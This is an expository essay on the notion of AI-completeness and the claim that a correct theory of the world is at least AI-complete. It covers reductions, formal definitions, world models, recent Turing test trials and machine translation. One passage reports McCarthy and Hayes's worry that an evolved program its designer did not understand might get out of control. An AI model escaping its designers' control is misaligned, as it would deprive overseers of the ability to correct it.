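# AI-Completeness and the Claim That a Correct Theory of the World Is at Least AI-Complete

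## What "AI-complete" means and the claim about theories of the world

AI researchers call a problem AI-complete when solving it would amount to building a machine with human-level general intelligence. For decades the standard examples were understanding language and interpreting images. The term is informal, but it is modeled on NP-completeness, which has an exact definition in the theory of computation.

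A stronger claim is that knowing the correct theory of the world is *at least* AI-complete, meaning as hard as general intelligence and perhaps harder. This matters for mathematical definitions of what an intelligent or safe machine should do, because many of them contain a symbol for the true workings of the machine's surroundings. If the claim holds, working out what that symbol stands for is at least as hard as building the machine.

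### Reductions, hardness and completeness

Suppose a driver has five parcels weighing 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 kilograms and wants to know whether they can be split between two vans so that both carry the same load. Computer scientists call this the partition problem. A related problem, subset sum, is to determine whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. A program that solves subset sum can also solve the driver's problem. The parcels weigh 30 kilograms in total, so the driver can use the program to check whether some of the weights add up to half of that, 15. They do, since 6 and 9 make 15, and so do the three remaining weights.

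This trick is a reduction, which solves problem A by using a solver for problem B. It shows that B is at least as hard as A, because a fast method for B would give a fast method for A. The direction is easy to get backwards. To show that a new problem is hard, one uses a hypothetical solver for it to solve an old problem that is already considered hard.

Partition and subset sum both belong to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one takes a long time. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be quickly reduced to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. An NP-complete problem is therefore at least as hard as every other problem in NP, but no harder than membership in NP allows. In 1972 Richard Karp proved 21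 problems NP-complete, including partition and subset sum, through chains of reductions from a problem that Stephen Cook had proved NP-complete the year before. A quick method for solving any one of these problems would give a quick method for solving all of them.

Some problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP but are not in NP themselves. One is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Someone with a solver for it could also settle any subset-sum question. They would write a program that tries every subset, stops if one hits the target and otherwise runs forever, then ask the solver whether that program stops. The same method works for every problem in NP, so the halting problem is NP-hard. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it in general, so it is not in NP. One could loosely call it "at least NP-complete", and the claim about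 theories of the world uses "at least" in the same way.

### How the term arose

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with NP-complete. An early use is in Erik Mueller's 1987 doctoral dissertation on daydreaming at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming*, Mueller and Dyer (1985) had described a program called DAYDREAMER, which invented scenarios using a loosened form of planning and a memory of past episodes. They held that people daydream to rehearse plans and learn from failures, among other things. In his dissertation, Mueller calls daydreaming another AI-complete problem, meaning that if we could solve any one problem of artificial intelligence, we could solve all the rest. Karp supported the analogous claim about NP-complete problems with reductions between them, which the AI version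 lacks.

The term "AI-complete" entered the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, in 1991. Yampolskiy reprints the entry in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012). According to the entry, a solution to an AI-complete problem "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", the synthesis of human-level intelligence, and such a problem is "in other words, just too hard". The examples are a system that sees as well as a human and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. Every attempt to build either one up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence it seemed to need, even though both may look like self-contained modules. The entry's evidence for AI-completeness is therefore that these attempts failed, since nobody had shown how to turn a vision system into a general intelligence.

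Small reductions between AI problems exist. Yampolskiy observes that if a program understood spoken questions as well as a person does, connecting it to ordinary text-to-speech software would let it handle written questions too. Understanding speech is therefore at least as hard as answering written questions, by the same reasoning as in the van-loading example. But the analogy lacks a counterpart to NP, an agreed and defined class of "AI problems". Several authors have tried to supply one, but according to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, people mostly use "AI-complete" to convey that a problem is qualitatively difficult.

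LessWrong also treats "AI-complete" and "AI-hard" as synonyms, but the claim about theories depends on the difference between them. Solving an AI-complete problem would amount to achieving human-level general intelligence, and an intelligence at that level could solve it. A problem that is "at least AI-complete", or AI-hard, is at least as difficult, but human-level intelligence might not be enough to solve it.

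Stuart Shapiro, editor of the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, named four AI-complete areas in an article in its 1992 edition. Natural-language understanding qualifies because it takes encyclopedic knowledge. Vision qualifies if "interpreting" an image is taken broadly enough, and problem solving qualifies almost by definition, since all of AI consists of problems to solve. The fourth area is knowledge representation and reasoning, which means storing knowledge explicitly and using it to produce more explicit knowledge. Shapiro called this "necessary and sufficient for producing general intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a later revision of the article, Shapiro counts as human-level whatever behaviour people commonly regard as part of human intelligence, and allows a program to beat every person at some tasks.

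Knowledge representation and reasoning is the closest of the four areas to the claim about theories of the world. It combines stored statements with a way of deriving new ones. But the claim depends on the statements being correct or complete, and Shapiro did not say they had to be.

### World models and formal specifications

A theory of the world is a set of statements, or a program, from which one can derive facts about the world. It is correct if what it implies is true. AI researchers more often speak of a *world model*, which is anything that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, whether people wrote it or a machine learned it. The environment is everything outside an agent that receives its actions and produces its observations.

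People use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict future observations and actions together. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes a broader definition, "some piece of software's model of the world". The idea is decades old. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a machine with a model of the world that could answer questions such as what will happen next, what will happen if it takes a certain action, and "What does he want?"

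The mathematical version is short. In Zhu's notation, slightly simplified, the environment has a state $s_t$ at time $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the next state follows a probability distribution $p$:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The agent usually sees only part of the state. Its *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to the history $h_t$ of what it has seen and done. If $r(s_t,a_t)$ measures how well things are going at each step, the agent's job over $T$ steps is to find

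$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

that is, the policy with the highest total reward on average.

This is a *formal specification*, a mathematical statement of what a system must do that is exact enough for a proof to refer to it. Some specifications can be proved without facts about the outside world. For example, a sorting program must return the same items in ascending order, and a proof that it does so only has to consider the program. But nobody can tell which policy is best under the formula above without knowing $p$, the way the environment really behaves. Zhu writes $p_\theta$ for a model that a machine has learned.

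McCarthy and Hayes expressed the same structure in logic. They showed how to construct a sentence of first-order logic that holds in all models of certain axioms exactly when a given strategy achieves a given goal. A program could then act on strategies it had proved correct. The axioms correspond to $p$ in the formula. If one of them is false of the real world, the strategy may fail even though the proof is valid.

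### Three readings of "correct theory"

People who speak of the correct theory of the world may mean the fundamental laws of physics. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, counts Newton's *Principia* of 1687 as the first unified mathematical world model. Given the initial positions and velocities of bodies, its laws of motion and gravitation yield, in principle, any later state of a mechanical system. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intelligence that computes the entire future. Besides the laws, it has the exact present state of everything and no limit on how much it can calculate.

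We can learn very little about a particular thing from laws alone. McCarthy and Hayes remark that physics treats a gas as a vast number of moving particles, but in practice people know only things like the pressure and temperature of a particular sample. Physics is also unfinished, though that may matter less than it seems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) says there is good reason to think the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and gives the example that quantum gravity appears irrelevant to present AI systems.

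A more demanding reading is a usable account of everything people reason about, including promises, prices, illnesses, where the keys are, and what a colleague meant by a remark. McCarthy and Hayes gave the classic statement of how this differs from physics. They call a representation *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. A collection of interacting particles qualifies, and so does a giant quantum-mechanical wave function. A representation is *epistemologically adequate* if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. Neither the particles nor the wave function can be used in practice to express "John is at home" or "dogs chase cats". They tentatively added *heuristic adequacy*, which a representation has if its language can express the reasoning steps someone actually goes through to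 solve a problem.

Even concrete proposals seldom make clear how much a theory of the world must cover. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed an AI that forms theories about the world without acting on it. *AI and World Models* notes that he leaves the scope of the AI's world model open, so it may include human social and mental life. *The Definition of AI in Terms of Multi Agent Systems* (2012) gives a practical reason for including other people. Every world with many agents has an equivalent description with only one, but accepting that other people exist makes the model simpler and easier to find.

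In a weaker sense, a correct theory can be a model good enough for one task. According to Zhu, a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. A weather model, for example, can ignore nearly everything except the atmosphere. For some tasks, people already have a complete theory of this kind. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives backgammon as a case in which the true probabilities of the environment are known, since the rules and the odds of two dice fully describe the game.

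In the argument below, a "theory of the world" means a usable account of everything people reason about. Nobody would call a narrow theory, such as the rules of backgammon, AI-complete. The argument would be a different one if the theory were only the laws of physics or a model for a single job.

### The argument in four steps

The claim seems to have no canonical statement in the literature. The following is a reconstruction from parts that appear in different places, usually where the writer was making a different point.

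1. Whoever had a correct and usable theory of the world could perform any intellectual task by computing with it.
2. Finding such a theory takes general intelligence.
3. No human being has one, so the problem may be harder than matching human intelligence. Hence "at least".
4. A specification that says "act as the correct theory shows to be best" therefore assumes the hardest part of the problem.

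Step 1, computing with the theory, is a reduction in the informal sense. A system with a usable theory could choose a treatment by deriving what each drug would do to the patient and picking the best result. It could pass for a human in conversation by deriving what a person would say next. McCarthy and Hayes come close to this idea when they split intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part represents the world in such a form that the solutions of problems follow from the facts expressed. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds those solutions and decides what to do. For them, an intelligent entity needs both parts, along with the ability to gather more information and to act. In step 1, the word "usable" covers the heuristic part.

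*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives the mathematical counterpart. It states that every AI problem can be written as maximising expected utility under $\mu$, the true probabilities with which the environment responds, and so is formally solved if $\mu$ is known. "Formally solved" means that a rigorous definition picks out a unique solution, not that any computer could find it in time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists experiments that cannot be simulated precisely enough as one of the limits on even superhuman systems, and gives weather, organisms and economies as examples. A theory could therefore be correct about all of these and still not provide a forecast for next month.

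**Finding the theory.** Step 1 alone would make the problem AI-hard. Step 2 adds that whatever finds the theory has to be intelligent. Without it, the correct theory might be short enough for somebody to find by luck or by a narrow method, and looking for it would be an easy way to reach general intelligence. But McCarthy and Hayes warned that it is "a very difficult task" to make common sense about the world exact enough for a machine to act on. *The Definition of AI in Terms of Multi Agent Systems* holds that the way to solve AI is through understanding the world, which means the machine must find a model of the unknown world in which it has been placed. This claim is that an intelligent machine has to find a model, whereas step 2 is that whatever finds the model has to be intelligent. The two claims amount to the same thing only if general intelligence is mostly the ability to find models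 of unknown worlds.

McCarthy and Hayes also described a route that requires no understanding from the designer, in which one simulates natural selection among computer programs in a demanding environment and waits for intelligence to evolve. They thought this might succeed but would be dangerous, since a program its designer did not understand might get out of control. Mutation and selection are not themselves intelligent, so step 2 covers this case only if it means that general intelligence appears somewhere along the way, either in the search or in what it produces.

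The claim includes the words "at least" because a human-level intelligence could solve an AI-complete problem, but the human record gives no assurance that it could find a correct theory of the world. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, recalls that reality looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries. The Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, seems computable to any finite precision, but it too may be mistaken or incomplete. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, say that humans have no absolute certainty about the true environment.

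Nobody has the theory yet, but that doesn't show that nobody could get it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason to think nobody could get it in full detail: an agent that lives inside its environment is smaller than the environment, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Soares gives a more specific example, a predictor that considers every possible world-program below a certain length that runs for at most $t$ steps per turn. Working through all of these programs takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn, so the world that contains it must also run for more than $t$ steps per turn. The predictor has ruled out all such worlds, and therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence.

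A close published relative of the "at least" concerns text. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* compares the best possible compression of text with Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Let $L$ be the probability distribution of the human's answers, $M$ that of the machine's, and $J$ the judge's own estimate of how humans answer. The judge's average surprise at answers drawn from a distribution $P$ is the cross entropy

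$$H_J(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log J(x),$$

and the machine wins when $H_J(M) < H_J(L)$, when its answers surprise the judge less than the human's do. If the judge's estimate is poor, this can happen although $M$ differs from $L$. A machine might win by always giving the reply the judge most expects. Compression is less forgiving, because the average length of the compressed text reaches its minimum only when $M = L$. So optimal compression is the harder problem. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), puts it more mildly, calling the modelling of natural-language text "AI-hard" and ideal compression equivalent to passing Turing's test. A perfect model of what people write is still only a fragment of a theory of the world.

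**What a specification assumes.** Step 4 is easiest to see in a working example. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a machine that has a safe default action and departs from it only on proof. After an observation $o$ it may take action $a$ if it can prove

$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o,\pi_{\mathrm{fb}}(o)),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{fb}}(o)$ is the default ("fallback") action and $EU$ gives the expected utility of an action. The function $EU$, they write, "contains essentially all of our agent's model of the environment", and they simply assume that the agent has a definition of it in the language of set theory. For their question, which is how a machine can trust the reasoning of its own successors, that is a fair assumption. An engineer who wanted to build the machine would have to write the definition.

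Orseau and Ring offer a formula for the best initial program to place in a computer that is itself part of the world, and present it as exactly the goal of people trying to build general intelligence. The formula contains a distribution $\rho$ over what the environment does. Soares objects in a footnote that someone must provide a $\rho$ that already characterises our beliefs about the environment, so the formula sheds little light on how a machine should arrive at such beliefs. This objection is nearly the same as step 4. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) applies the worry to safety, arguing that because an agent needs a physical implementation and the laws of physics are not settled, "there is no provable constraint on its future behavior".

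A standard reply is to specify a *prior* instead of the correct theory. The prior gives competing theories initial weights, which evidence then adjusts. Orseau and Ring call it "arguably non-realistic" to take $\rho$ as an accurate model of the real world, and prefer to read it as a mixture of all possible environments, weighted by what humans know. Bengio's proposal takes the same approach, which according to *AI and World Models* lets it assign probabilities to an action's risks without committing to a unique theory of the world. Someone still has to decide which theories get any weight, and Soares asks what set of possible environments is certain to contain the real one.

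## Formal definitions of AI-completeness

Between 2003 and 2012, there were three attempts to define the missing counterpart to NP, a class of AI problems. All three count a problem as an AI problem if humans can solve it. They differ on what makes such a problem hard, and only the 2012 proposal defines "AI-complete" in a way that we can test against theories of the world.

### Hardness by consensus

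In November 1999, Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted thousands of times. Both schools finished with more than 21,000 votes, while no other school reached 1,000. To block such programs, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues proposed in *CAPTCHA* (2003) a test that a computer can generate and grade, and that most people pass but current programs fail. To argue that such a test is secure, they had to define a hard AI problem.

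They define an AI problem as a triple $(S, D, f)$. $S$ is a set of instances, such as distorted pictures of words. $D$ is a probability distribution that fixes how often each instance comes up, and $f$ gives the right answer to each. Some fraction of people must be able to answer correctly with a probability above a threshold $\delta$. A program $A$ is a $(\delta,\tau)$ solution if it never takes longer than time $\tau$ and

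$$\Pr_{x \leftarrow D}[A(x) = f(x)] \ge \delta.$$

The problem is *$(\delta,\tau)$-hard* if no current program achieves this and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. A test qualifies as a CAPTCHA only if any program that passes it could be used to solve a hard AI problem. The hard problem therefore reduces to passing the test, which is the usual direction for a hardness reduction.

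Von Ahn and colleagues had a reason for basing their definition on consensus, though it looks like a weak basis. The human brain, seen as a mechanism, is a program that passes any test people pass, so nobody can prove that no such program exists. The difficulty must therefore lie in finding the program. Cryptographers similarly assume, without proof, that nobody can quickly factor very large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues concede that their assumption is more questionable, since many AI researchers expect all hard AI problems to be solved eventually. They also ask readers not to inspect the definition "with a philosophical eye".

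A problem that is hard in this sense can stop being hard. Šekrst (2020), in *AI-Completeness*, reports that Ye and colleagues built a program in 2018 that read the text CAPTCHAs of several websites with 100% accuracy, in a twentieth of a second each on an ordinary PC. This did not lead to general intelligence, and the 2003 definition does not imply that it should have, because it treats each problem separately. Particular problems can be connected (a program that recovers the original picture from a distorted one can also be used to label it), but the definition does not identify any problem whose solution would solve all the others.

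### Counting the human's share of the work

Eyal Amir wanted a theory that would connect AI problems. According to the University of Illinois, where he worked, he thought AI researchers had missed the underlying computational issue by splitting problems up and solving the pieces in isolation. He planned to put a human into the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) presented the result.

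In their *human-assisted Turing machine*, the human is an oracle, a black box that the program can send questions to. In the simplest version the human answers any question of a suitable kind in one step. Yampolskiy describes their refinements, in which answers take longer for longer questions, are right only with some probability, or depend on how much the human earns. The cost of solving a problem is a pair

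$$\langle \varphi_H, \varphi_M \rangle,$$

where $\varphi_H$ is the amount of work for the human and $\varphi_M$ the amount for the machine.

Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013), in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems*, work through one of Shahaf and Amir's examples. There are $n$ items, each with a measured value $x$, and an item belongs to class 1 if $x$ exceeds some threshold $w$, and to class 0 otherwise. The machine does not know $w$, but a person can classify any item correctly. Asking the person about every item takes $n$ answers. The machine can instead sort the items by $x$ and ask only about the middle one. If that item is in class 1, so is every item above it; if it is in class 0, so is every item below it. The machine then repeats the process on the remaining half. This reduces the human's work to about $\log_2 n$ answers, or about ten for 1,000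 items.

Šekrst gives the pairs for two standard AI tasks. For recognising printed text of length $n$, the pair is probably $\langle O(1), \mathrm{poly}(n)\rangle$, where $O(\cdot)$ ignores constant factors. The human's work does not grow with the length of the text, while the machine's grows polynomially. This is plausible because a printed text uses a fixed set of letter shapes, and a person might need to name each shape only once.

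The complexity of a Turing test of $n$ sentences depends on whether the human remembers the conversation. If the human does, the machine passes on each sentence once and the complexity is $\langle O(n), O(n)\rangle$. Otherwise, the machine has to resend the whole history every time, a total of $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ sentences, so its share rises to $O(n^2)$. For 20 sentences, it sends 210 instead of 20. If reading time counts, the human's share also rises to $O(n^2)$.

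These numbers measure how much human help a known method needs. In the Turing test, the human does all the thinking and the machine only carries messages. The model is also idealised. Crouser and colleagues note that people tire, make mistakes and sometimes need more information to answer, and that one human step may require enormously more resources than one machine step. Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014), in *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation*, used a later version, the Human Oracle Model, to compare existing systems that use human work. This approach is good for planning how much human and machine work such systems need, but it does not identify which problems would give us general intelligence if we solved them.

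### Yampolskiy's human oracle

Yampolskiy addressed that question in 2012, using an oracle that stands for humanity as a whole. It takes a string of symbols as input and returns another string. One version, HumanBest, can compute whatever any human mind can compute. The other, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds. The definitions follow those for NP closely:

- An *AI problem* is one that the human oracle can solve.
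- A problem is *AI-complete* if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every AI problem into it.
- A problem is *AI-hard* if some AI-complete problem reduces to it. That is, a program could solve the AI-complete problem in polynomial time if it were allowed to consult a solver for the AI-hard one.
- A problem is *AI-easy* if a program could solve it in polynomial time by consulting a solver for some AI problem.

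Every AI-complete problem is therefore AI-hard as well. An AI-hard problem fails to be AI-complete only when it lies beyond the human oracle.

Stephen Cook identified the first NP-complete problem, and later proofs used it as a starting point. Yampolskiy uses the Turing test in the same way for AI-completeness. His argument has three reductions.

1. **From any human-solvable problem to the Turing test.** The problem arrives as a string and its solution is a string. The judge types the first string as a question and expects the second as the answer. A machine that passes the test gives the answer a human would give, so it solves the problem. The test is also an AI problem itself, because it calls for human-level performance and the oracle has that by definition.
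2. **From the Turing test to question answering.** Suppose we have a program that answers questions as well as people do. A second program turns each of the judge's remarks into a question, consults the first program and sends back its answer as the reply. The questions must be able to refer to earlier ones. Yampolskiy thought that machines such as IBM's Watson, which had just done remarkably well against human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could already handle stand-alone questions.
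3. **From question answering to speech understanding.** This step is the text-to-speech reduction given above.

Together, these mean that a program that understood speech as well as a person could answer written questions. It could therefore pass the Turing test, and so could solve every problem that people can solve.

Chess does not qualify, because a starting position on an ordinary board can't hold enough information to encode most questions a judge might ask. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most $13^{64}$ arrangements. These can encode at most about 237 bits, or around 30 characters of text.

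### Programming, a problem that may exceed human ability

Yampolskiy defines programming as turning a description in ordinary language into source code that meets all of its requirements, including unstated ones. For example, a student asked to write a tic-tac-toe program will infer that it shouldn't take a minute to respond.

Programming is AI-hard because the Turing test reduces to it. For each remark $S$ by the judge, the solver writes a program that responds to $S$ as an average human would, and running the program produces the reply. To be AI-complete, programming would also have to be an AI problem, but Yampolskiy argues that many programming assignments are beyond the human oracle. His example is "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which he says "is not known to be an AI-Problem".

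This example was weak even in 2012, because a problem not known to be solvable by humans may still be solvable by them. It no longer works at all, because people have since built programs that pass. The argument works better with a different assignment, such as writing a program that prints the two prime factors of a particular 10,000-digit number within a minute. A short program that does this exists, since it only has to contain the factors and print them, but for a well-chosen number nobody knows how to find that program.

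### Applying the definitions to theories of the world

"State the correct theory of the world" is in the same position. Nobody has such a theory, and HumanBest can do only what some human mind can do, so as far as anyone knows, the problem lies outside the class of AI problems and isn't AI-complete. The strongest label that could apply to it is AI-hard, which is exactly what "at least AI-complete" means. Yampolskiy mentions that Demasi and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2010, using "AGI-hard" for problems at least as hard as any that require human-level intelligence.

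Showing that a problem is AI-hard requires a reduction, for instance from the Turing test; it is not enough that humans cannot solve the problem. Suppose a solver outputs the correct theory $T$. A program that uses $T$ to reply to a judge must express the conversation so far in the language of $T$ and supply the particulars that $T$ leaves open, such as what sort of person is supposed to be typing. It must then derive, in polynomial time, what that person would say. The laws of physics alone would not be enough. If $T$ is a usable account of everything people reason about, the reduction works, but only because "usable" already implies that the derivation is feasible.

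Alternatively, the solver could answer any question about what the correct theory implies. The program would then query it for what an average person would type next. This reduction is immediate, but the solver is now a question-answering system with a higher standard of accuracy. Its hardness follows from the hardness of question answering, so the concept of a theory adds nothing to the argument.

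In complexity theory, a problem is a family of questions, and a problem with a single fixed answer counts as trivial because some program prints that answer. $T$ is a single fixed answer, so if having $T$ made the Turing test easy, a program with $T$ built in would pass quickly without consulting a solver. This is not a contradiction, but it shows that polynomial-time reductions measure the wrong thing, because they concern how long the best possible program would run, and the difficulty with a theory of the world is that we don't have it.

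The 2003 definition comes closer, since under it a problem is hard when no current program solves it and researchers expect that writing one that does would be difficult. Read similarly, the claim would be that anyone who found $T$ could build a general intelligence with little further work. This is sensible, but it can't be proved in any of the three formalisms.

### Weaknesses in the reductions and the oracle

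The reductions in Yampolskiy's chain change only how the question is delivered. By contrast, Karp's proof that subset sum is NP-complete ultimately turns questions about logical formulas into questions about lists of numbers, a connection that is not obvious from the problems themselves.

A theory of completeness can reasonably start with a problem that is complete almost by construction. NP has such a problem, which asks whether some short hint would make a given program accept a given input within a given time. NP-completeness became useful because so many ordinary problems turned out to be complete as well. Similar results are mostly missing for AI-completeness. Yampolskiy lists machine translation, word-sense disambiguation, foreign policy and dreaming as candidates that other people had proposed, but gives no proof for any of them.

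The step from human-solvable problems to the Turing test also has a gap. A machine passes the test by giving the answer a person would give, which is often not the right answer. HumanBest can do whatever the best surgeon or mathematician can do, but someone who asks a stranger to prove a hard theorem expects to hear "no idea", and a machine imitating the stranger should say the same. A solver for the Turing test therefore need not solve the problems that HumanBest solves. The step is sounder with HumanAverage, but the class then includes only what an average person can do, which falls well short of the research ability needed to look for a theory of the world.

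Both versions of the oracle are underspecified. People give conflicting answers, so a union of all minds needs a way to choose among those answers, and choosing the best one may be as hard as the original problem. Essays can't be averaged the way numbers can, so Yampolskiy suggests replacing the average, where necessary, with an aggregate of the kind used in wisdom-of-crowds research, but he doesn't specify the aggregation rule.

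The definition of an AI problem sets no time limit on the human solver, and von Ahn and colleagues say that their solvers may need hundreds of years. But Crouser and colleagues observe that a person with enough paper and pencils can carry out any computation by hand. With unlimited time, the class of human-solvable problems therefore includes every problem a computer can solve. No problem could be complete for that class, because for any computable problem there is a harder one that can't be reduced to it in polynomial time. Yampolskiy forbids the oracle to use a computer except to convert input and output, but this doesn't make the class any smaller if the human can do the computer's work by hand.

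If the human is limited to one lifetime, they can read only a finite number of characters, so every AI problem has finitely many instances and a table could in principle store all the answers. Every AI problem then reduces trivially to every other, and nearly all of them, including chess, are AI-complete. Shahaf and Amir avoid this result by stipulating an oracle that handles questions of any length with a stated complexity. This oracle is mathematically well behaved but unlike any human.

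### Machines that pass the Turing test

If the Turing test is AI-complete, a machine that passes it should be able to solve every problem people can solve. This prediction became testable in 2025. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two preregistered trials, one with 126 psychology students in San Diego and one with 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Each participant played eight rounds, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

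Jones and Bergen mainly tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games, the prompt only instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. In others, it also described a persona, a shy young person who is familiar with internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

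| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the humans significantly more often than chance in both groups. Without it, both main models did significantly worse than chance against the students. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not just guessing.

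Later results are similar. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has much less training data and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona prompt and set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the preregistered criterion for passing, but with so few games the result is also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The model was also told how long the human's answer was. Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only two.

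Machines have done worse in larger but easier tests. *Who are you?* (2026) describes one with over 1.5 million players, who chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against bots. The paper also points out that Turing gave the figures of five minutes and 70% as a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as the pass mark they are commonly believed to be.

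Nobody thinks GPT-4.5 could do everything people can do, so either the Turing test is not AI-complete or these trials were not the test in Yampolskiy's proof. The proof requires a machine that responds like a human to every possible question, including the encoded form of every human-solvable problem. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The distribution $D$ in the 2003 definition captures this difference, since succeeding on the questions that strangers ask in five minutes is a different problem from succeeding on all questions.

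The trials also confirm the gap in the first reduction. The persona prompt stated that the model did not have expansive knowledge of the world and should not pretend to. Lack of knowledge was among the most accurate reasons interrogators had for judging a witness human. To pass, a machine must therefore withhold answers it could give, which makes it a poor solver for other problems. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it.

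Yampolskiy also lists judging a Turing test as a candidate AI-complete problem. If both judging and passing were AI-complete, a machine that could do one should be able to do the other. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's trials into a benchmark for machine judges. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), language models recognised a large share of the humans but had trouble identifying the other machines, even though the machines' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. Judging and passing seem to be separate abilities, at least for the models in that experiment, some of which were small.

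In 2012 Yampolskiy wrote that no program had solved programming outside strictly restricted domains, but machines now write much of the world's software. This doesn't refute the label "AI-hard", which applies to the problem of handling every assignment. The definitions cover only the general problem, and neither a long record of useful programs nor a pass in a five-minute conversation shows that a machine has solved it.

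### Later views

Šekrst rejects the request not to look at the 2003 definition philosophically. She holds that AI-completeness still has no full mathematical formalisation, and she doubts that exact solutions matter. In the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, people find good routes without finding the best ones. Finding the right weights for even a three-node neural network is NP-complete, yet engineers train far larger networks well enough to use them. She sees no reason to demand more of a machine than of the people it is supposed to match.

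If she is right, human-level intelligence requires only a good enough theory of the world, not a correct one. This supports the "at least" in the claim. It also weakens any argument that an engineer must have the correct theory before building an intelligent machine, though not the argument that an engineer must have it before proving that the machine will behave well.

Šekrst also raises a doubt that goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program could answer in perfect Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols and still understand none of it. On this view, even a solution to an AI-complete problem might only simulate understanding. This doubt does not affect the claim about theories of the world, which concerns what a machine can work out and do.

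Groppe and Jain, in *The Way Forward with AI-Complete Problems* (2024), return to something close to the original usage. They call a problem AI-complete if a machine needs general intelligence to match people at it, and say that current systems solve only restricted versions of such problems. By this standard, calling a problem AI-complete is a prediction that no narrower system will match people at the unrestricted version, and the problem loses the label if one does.

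## Machine translation and knowledge of the world

If "AI-complete" is a prediction that no narrow system will match people at a task, translation is a good test of it. The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a similar prediction in 1960, long before the term existed. He argued that a machine could not translate as well as a person because it would have to know what people know about the world. Machines now translate many kinds of text about as well as professional translators, so anyone who calls translation AI-complete needs to account for that success.

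### The box in the pen

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) argues that a machine cannot translate as well as a qualified human unless someone corrects its output. In Bar-Hillel's example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. If the target language has separate words for these, the translator has to choose. Any competent reader picks the playpen without noticing that there was a choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

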